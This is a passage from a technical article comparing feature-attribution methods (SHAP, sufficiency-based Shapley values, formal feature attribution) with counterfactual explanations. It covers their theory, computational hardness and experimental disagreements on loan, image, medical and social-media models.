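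Their main proposal keeps the Shapley formula and uses the value function from their self-duality result. This function is 1 for sufficient reasons and 0 for all other sets.

For "x₁ or not x₂" at (1, 1), v is 0 for the empty set and for {2}, and 1 for {1} and {1, 2}. Adding x₁ raises v from 0 to 1 in both orders, while adding x₂ never changes it. The Shapley values are therefore (1, 0).

With this v, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient, so no contribution is negative and none cancel. If i belongs to a minimal sufficient reason, adding it to the other features in that set raises v from 0 to 1, so its score is positive. Conversely, if i has a positive score, adding it to some insufficient set T makes T sufficient. The enlarged set then contains a minimal sufficient reason, which must include i because otherwise T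 would already have been sufficient.

The new value function also works when the classes have no numerical order. The usual one averages the model's output, so it needs numbers for classes such as "approve", "reject" and "refer", and different numbers give different scores. Létoffé and colleagues describe a simpler remedy for this problem, which replaces the output with 1 if the class stays the same and 0 if it changes, then averages as before. They tested it on six small decision trees with several classes. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. But for a classifier with two classes coded as 0 and 1, the remedy changes at most the signs of the scores, so x₂ would still score −1/8 in "x₁ or not x₂".

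Scores based on sufficiency also discard information. A set that preserves the decision for 99 per cent of inputs has no higher value than the empty set. The scores also do not show that x₂ = 1 was evidence against the decision. They do not solve the problem of recourse either, because the Shapley values that lenders A and B share are already based on sufficiency.

The other drawback is that the new scores are hard to compute. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a corrected Shapley value could be both right and fast to compute. Such a value would be zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, and identifying irrelevant features is NP-complete for a family of logical circuits whose usual Shapley values are easy to compute. Létoffé and colleagues later confirmed that the new scores are NP-hard to compute for these circuits.

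*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* therefore describes nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, nuSHAP also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This makes the check fast, but the guarantee covers only those inputs. A set of features can pass because few sampled inputs share its values, which is likely when there are many features.

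Its rankings often differ from SHAP's. Average agreement between the two methods' top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. The paper describes this as essentially no correlation, which fits the result for the digits but not for the flowers. Exact computation remains an open problem.

Researchers outside this group have accepted parts of the criticism. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how responsible each fact in a database is for a query's answer, proposes measures derived from the Shapley value that might overcome the theoretical drawbacks of SHAP scores. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading scores among the known limitations of Shapley explanations and notes that the choice of value function strongly affects the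 result.

### Counting minimal sufficient reasons

Formal feature attribution scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it, rather than by the Shapley formula, so irrelevant features score zero by definition. This share is the Holler–Packel score for sufficient reasons. The table compares this method with the two kinds of Shapley value.

| Classifier and input | Shapley, average output | Shapley, sufficiency | Formal feature attribution |
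|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or not x₂, at (1, 1) | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| x₂ if x₁ = 1, otherwise x₃, at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |
| x₁ or all of x₂ to x₁₀, every feature 1 | 0.40, then 0.01 each | 9/10, then 1/90 each | 1/2 each |

The last row shows a drawback of this simplicity. Formal feature attribution gives x₁, which guarantees the decision by itself, the same score as a feature that needs eight others to do so. Huang and Marques-Silva had suggested a similar count that weights smaller sets more heavily, which would give x₁ the higher score.

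Counting is also computationally hard. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) show in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing the scores is #P-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that researchers generally consider harder than NP-complete problems. This holds even when every minimal contrastive reason is given and each contains just two features. In that case, we can draw the features as points and each contrastive reason as a line joining two of them. A minimal sufficient reason is then a minimal set of points that touches every line, and counting such sets is known to be hard.

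In practice, software lists as many minimal sufficient reasons as time allows and calculates the shares from those. Searching for contrastive reasons also turns up a varied collection of sufficient reasons, and the estimates improve quickly. Searching for sufficient reasons directly completes the list sooner, although the early ones resemble each other. Yu and colleagues start with the contrastive search and switch to the direct one when the contrastive reasons either become much smaller than the sufficient ones or stabilize in size.

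They tested this on 75 images and short texts, using tree ensembles with 25 to 40 trees per class. Computing exact scores took an average of 59 minutes per input with the switch, 54 minutes when the software searched only for sufficient reasons, and more than five hours when it searched only for contrastive ones. The slowest input took more than eight hours even with the switch. The researchers had shrunk the images to 10 by 10 pixels to make computing exact scores feasible.

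## Experiments that compare scores, sets and counterfactuals

Even exact scores and exact minimal sets can point to different features. Experiments on trained models show how often this happens. A difference is real disagreement only if both explanations use the same features, replacement values, queried quantity, total and translation rule. Most of the evidence comes from small tabular-data models built before 2025. None of the comparisons below involves a large language model, so they are weak evidence about how explanations of such models would compare.

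### Changing only the top features

If a high score marks a feature that the decision depends on, changing that feature should often reverse the decision. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues tested this with their search-based estimates of necessity and sufficiency. They trained neural networks on data about income (8 features), LendingClub loans (8) and German credit (20). For 200 people per dataset, they ranked the features with LIME and SHAP, then used DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues to search for one to eight different counterfactuals per person.

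The necessity test let the counterfactual search change only the first, second or third feature in the ranking. On German credit, none of these features had a success rate above 50 per cent, and many were below 30. When the search could change everything outside the top three, it succeeded almost every time. The pattern was weaker on the income data. LendingClub was different because one feature dominates it, a seven-level grade that the company assigns to each loan. LIME ranked the grade first for 98 per cent of people and SHAP for 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always produced one counterfactual, but the success rate fell quickly when the search had to find more.

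The design of the test explains part of these results. On German credit, a single feature is compared with 17 others. The measure counts only distinct counterfactuals, and a yes-or-no feature has only one other value. When the search has to find eight counterfactuals, such a feature cannot score above 12.5 per cent, and a grade with seven levels cannot score above 75 per cent. The results for one counterfactual are therefore the fairest. Within the top three, features with higher scores usually had higher necessity, so the scores carried some information about which changes work. The exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on the income data, which was usually education.

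To estimate sufficiency, they fixed one top feature and let the search change all the others. On the income and German credit data, this made almost no difference to the search, so sufficiency was close to 0. With DiCE, even the loan grade's sufficiency stayed below 20 per cent. It was higher with the method of Wachter and colleagues, but mainly because that search often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals, which inflates the measure. Fixing all top three features gave similarly low values.

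These low values are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they seem, because few single features could pass such a test. Even low income, lender A's highest-scoring sign, fails it.

*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* reports a comparison that is fairer in one respect, because every method could remove the same number of image segments. The classifier was MobileNet V2, which distinguishes 1,001 classes. A counterfactual search, LIME and SHAP each ran ten times on every one of 100 cat photographs. Stability is the number of segments that appeared in all ten explanations divided by the number that appeared in at least one.

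| Method | Removal changes the class | Stability | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | 100% | 100% | 2.8 s |
| LIME | 48.7% | 68.3% | 26.1 s |
| SHAP | 61.9% | 60.0% | 34.8 s |

The search scores 100 per cent by design, since it stops only when the class changes. The other two figures are more informative because they show that the top segments were often not enough to change the class, although another set of the same size was. Some of this gap comes from sampling error, as the low stability shows. Some also arises because LIME and SHAP score segments by their effect on one class, while a change of class also depends on how the other classes respond. The same paper shows that a score for one class can reveal little about those responses. Heat maps of a chihuahua photograph looked almost the same whether they explained the score for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" or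 "tennis ball".

### Why the rankings differ

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues also compared LIME's and SHAP's scores with how often each feature changed in the counterfactuals. On the LendingClub data, all the methods agreed well because the loan grade dominated. On German credit, the correlation between DiCE's frequencies and either LIME's or SHAP's scores was below 0.25, and it could turn negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. For 98 per cent of people, DiCE most often changed the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant had to support, which LIME ranked only 13th and 18th.

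The counterfactual methods also produced different results from each other. On German credit, the frequencies from the method of Wachter and colleagues correlated more strongly with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE. One likely reason is that DiCE's diversity term makes it change less influential features too.

This comparison met few of the matching conditions. SHAP replaced each feature with its median, while the counterfactual searches chose values that flipped the decision. The frequencies also did not add up to a fixed total, and they included changes that weren't needed to flip the decision. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues' scores for the earlier model, which returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, show how much these choices matter. The input is again (1, 1), and both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

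| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median as replacement | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SHAP, training data as replacement | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Frequency, DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Frequency, Wachter and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.975 |

Replacing x₂ with its median lowers it to about 0.5, which leaves the sum right at the threshold. The decision stays the same, so x₂ scores 0. When the replacement values come from the training data, half of them are below the median and flip the decision. The two SHAP rows therefore differ only in their replacement values.

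Another problem is that the frequencies add up to almost two changes per counterfactual, although lowering either feature alone would flip the decision. Nearly every counterfactual therefore contained an unnecessary change, and the frequencies barely distinguished the two features.

The same mismatches affect the largest test by Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, which used a network that predicts whether an emergency department will admit a patient. The network uses 222 features: 13 from triage (the first assessment of how urgent a case is), 9 demographic features, and 200 yes-or-no features for complaints such as chest pain. DiCE's frequencies assigned the most importance to triage features, LIME to complaints, and SHAP to demographic features. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated. Someone checking the network for bias could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on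 the method.

SHAP probably gives complaints low scores because it replaces each feature's value with the median. Few patients have any particular complaint, so the median is "absent". A complaint that the patient does not have already equals its replacement and must score 0, but a counterfactual can add it. For this network, the search found a full set of eight distinct counterfactuals for only 53 of the 200 patients.

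Even so, the hospital test revealed a weakness in LIME's ranking. Changing the feature LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. For about 26 per cent of patients, this third feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse. DiCE's frequencies placed severity level among the top ten features for more than 60 per cent of patients.

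### Removing the mismatches one at a time

Albini, Sharma and colleagues measured how much each mismatch contributes. They trained XGBoost models on data about home equity credit (23 features), Lending Club loans (20) and income (12), and explained 1,000 predictions. As in the tests of Counterfactual SHAP, each person's counterfactuals were the 100 nearest people with the other decision. They then changed one part of the calculation at a time and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the feature rankings before and after each change. This correlation is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

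| Change to the calculation | Correlation before and after |
|---|---|
| Normalise the frequencies | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Remove superfluous changes, frequency scores | 0.03 to 0.77 |
| Remove superfluous changes, Shapley scores | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Explain F instead of f, original counterfactuals | 0.89 |
| Explain F instead of f, superfluous changes removed | 0.94 to 0.97 |

Normalising hardly changed the rankings, although it moved lender A's past default from first place to a tie. Lender A's change sets contain one or two signs, so dividing by their size affects the ranking. Real people probably differ from each other on most features, so their counterfactuals would all have a similar number of changes and normalising would barely affect the order.

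Removing superfluous changes had a much larger effect. At a correlation of 0.03, barely more than half of the feature pairs keep their order, so the original frequencies were almost useless for predicting the corrected ranking. A raw frequency mostly reflects how the applicant differs from other people, including on features that the model ignores. Shapley scores changed less because a change that never affects the model's output already adds nothing to them.

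The theorem on maximally sparse counterfactuals guarantees that the two scores are equal once all the conditions hold, so the experiment did not need to test whether they agree at that point. It shows that SHAP and raw frequencies can differ greatly, as they do on German credit, without implying contradictory things about what the model does.

### Disagreements that remain after matching

The loan study by Fernández-Loría and colleagues avoids most of these mismatches. They took 71,938 three-year Lending Club loans with the same interest rate and trained a logistic regression with 12 features on 70 per cent of them. A simulated lender refused anyone whose estimated risk of default was above 23 per cent. SHAP and the counterfactual search both explained this decision rather than the estimated risk, and both replaced removed features with their means. They compared the scores with the change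 sets directly, so they needed no rule to turn sets into scores.

SHAP gave the loan amount the highest score for all four refused applications examined. Loans 1 and 4 had the same most important features but very different change sets. Loan 1 had six minimal change sets and loan 4 had 15, and the only one they shared was the loan amount alone. Raising the income to the average would have been enough to get loan 4 approved, but loan 1 would also have needed another change, such as a longer credit history.

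In another test, the researchers allowed only the loan amount and income to change for loan 4. Each had a Shapley value of 1/2, and changing either one was enough to get the loan. The researchers then lowered the lender's risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now had to change both, but the Shapley values were still 1/2 each. This is the same problem as with the two lenders with identical scores, but in a model trained on real loans. The scores and change sets did not contradict each other, but only the change sets showed that the lender had become stricter.

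The conflict is sharper in a small example from the same paper, where a decision is positive if only feature 1 is present, only feature 2 is present, or all three features are present. For an input with all three, removing any one reverses the decision, so the minimal change sets are {1}, {2} and {3}. Yet the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because feature 3's positive and negative contributions cancel. With the value function based on sufficient reasons, each feature would score 1/3.

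Fernández-Loría and colleagues report a similar pattern in a system that decides which households should receive a charity's letters. One XGBoost model predicts the probability of a donation, another predicts its size, and the system multiplies the two. For one household, the average size of past gifts appeared in all six change sets, but its SHAP score in the model for donation size was negative. This evidence is weaker than the loan study's because the SHAP scores explained each model separately, while the change sets explained the combined decision. The difference could come from that mismatch.

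Changing the replacement values altered the loan explanations considerably. In a second calculation, Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced each feature with the value a regression predicted from the other features of approved applicants. Loan 1's amount was $16,122 above the mean but only $123 above the predicted value. The amount no longer appeared in the change sets, and income became the main reason for refusal. They conclude that similar applicants ask for similar amounts. However, all the loans had the same interest rate and term, so the monthly instalment almost determines the amount. A regression that includes the instalment can predict even a very unusual amount, so the small difference is only weak evidence that the loan was typical.

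### When the scores are only estimates

When a model has many features, two runs of SHAP can give different results for the same prediction. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user was over 50 from which of 10,822 Facebook pages they had liked. A simulated advertiser targeted the 1 per cent of users with the highest predictions, including a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. The researchers ran SHAP five times on this user's prediction, with 4,100 samples per run. The top three pages varied, and only Paul McCartney's was always among them. The same three pages came up in every run only after the researchers increased the sample size eightfold, which raised the time per run from 3 to 21 seconds.

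The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second. It found five pages, including Paul McCartney's and Elvis Presley's, and removing the user's like from any one of them would have stopped the advertisement from being shown. This case was easy because the predicted probability, 42 per cent, was just above the threshold of 41.1 per cent, so removing a little evidence was enough. But the difference in speed also held for a random sample of 500 targeted users, where finding one counterfactual for each user took about 15 seconds in total and running SHAP five times for each took about an hour. For the users with the most likes, usually only one page stayed in SHAP's top three across all five runs.

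Before comparing estimated scores with a change set, researchers should therefore check whether repeated estimates of the scores agree. If they don't, a disagreement with the change set may disappear with a larger sample.

### Using scores to find counterfactuals

Scores can guide a search for counterfactuals but cannot replace it. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* turns LIME and SHAP into search methods. Each method ranks the features that are present, such as words or visited pages, and removes them in that order until the class changes. At lender A, the search would stop after removing low income, while at lender B it would also have to remove the past default. The ranking is the same for both lenders, so finding this difference requires the extra runs of the model.

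On 13 datasets, both versions found reasonable counterfactuals, though not always the smallest, and their computing times were low and stable. The SHAP version worked less well when one class was much rarer than the other. The paper therefore favours the LIME version as an alternative to the word-deletion search, since word deletion is usually faster but less reliable. Because these methods test every candidate on the model, misleading scores can make the search less efficient but cannot produce a false counterfactual.

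*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) uses attribution scores to reduce the number of changes in counterfactuals that another method has already found. In its example, a shop wants more visitors to register. One plan gets two visitors to register by changing both the spending and the number of clicks of each. Another also gets two visitors to register but changes only one number for each, so it needs two changes instead of four.

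Their method, COLA, works in four steps:

1. Run any counterfactual method on a group of inputs.
2. Pair the inputs with the counterfactuals so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. An input can be paired with several counterfactuals in different proportions.
3. Calculate Shapley values for each input, with its paired counterfactuals as the replacement values.
4. Choose a fixed number of changes at random, with larger scores more likely to be chosen, and take the new values from the counterfactuals.

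Across four datasets, twelve models and five counterfactual methods, COLA achieved the same target effects with 26 to 45 per cent of the original changes, so more than half were unnecessary for those targets. This fits the finding that superfluous changes distort raw frequencies. COLA cannot remove changes from a counterfactual that already makes as few as possible.

The scores and counterfactuals in COLA use the same replacement values, but the scores explain the model's numerical output f, so a high score does not guarantee that changing the feature will flip the decision. You et al. also found that using scores calculated independently of the counterfactuals can lead to counterproductive changes. A feature may matter in comparison with typical people but not for reaching a particular counterfactual.

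They support the pairing step with a theorem. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, then

W₁(f(x), y*) ≤ L √(Σ pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − rⱼ‖²)

Here W₁ measures the distance between the group's current outputs and the target outputs y*, rⱼ is a counterfactual, and pᵢⱼ is the weight of its pairing with input xᵢ. The chosen pairing minimizes the right-hand side, but the left-hand side is the same for every pairing and does not involve the shortened counterfactuals. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer close pairs, while the evidence that they lead to fewer changes comes from the experiments.

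### Measures that stand in for a user

A person who receives a list of scores may try to change the features at the top. Albini, Long and colleagues simulate this with a measure they call counterfactual-ability. They change the top features in the direction that the counterfactuals suggest until the decision flips, then measure how far the person had to move relative to others in the data. An explanation does well if it leads to a closer counterfactual than SHAP's scores do. On public datasets with tree ensembles, they found that Counterfactual SHAP did better than existing methods. The measure somewhat favours Counterfactual SHAP, because counterfactuals supply both the directions in the test and the replacement values used to compute the scores. Deletion tests similarly favour methods that share their removal rule.

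Albini, Sharma and colleagues used the same measure in their later comparison, along with necessity, sufficiency and the plausibility of the resulting inputs. The SHAP-based methods performed similarly on all four measures, with the main exception of plausibility on the Lending Club data, where removing superfluous changes can make the inputs less realistic. The frequency-based methods differed substantially from each other, which again shows how much they depend on sparsity.

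These measures assume that a person can make the suggested changes and that a shorter distance means less effort. The Facebook study also considers whether the reader recognises the features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues modified their search to prefer popular pages. For one user, this replaced two obscure pages with four well-known ones, including those of Pink Floyd and *American Idol*. The longer explanation may be easier to understand, but they did not test this on users.

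Fernández-Loría and colleagues cite a 2019 field study of a radiology department where AI systems slowed the doctors down. The systems' recommendations often conflicted with the doctors' judgement, and the doctors, who could not see the reasons for them, often relied on their own diagnoses. A controlled experiment could give similar groups of doctors the same recommendations with scores, feature sets or counterfactuals, and compare how well each group recognises the system's mistakes.
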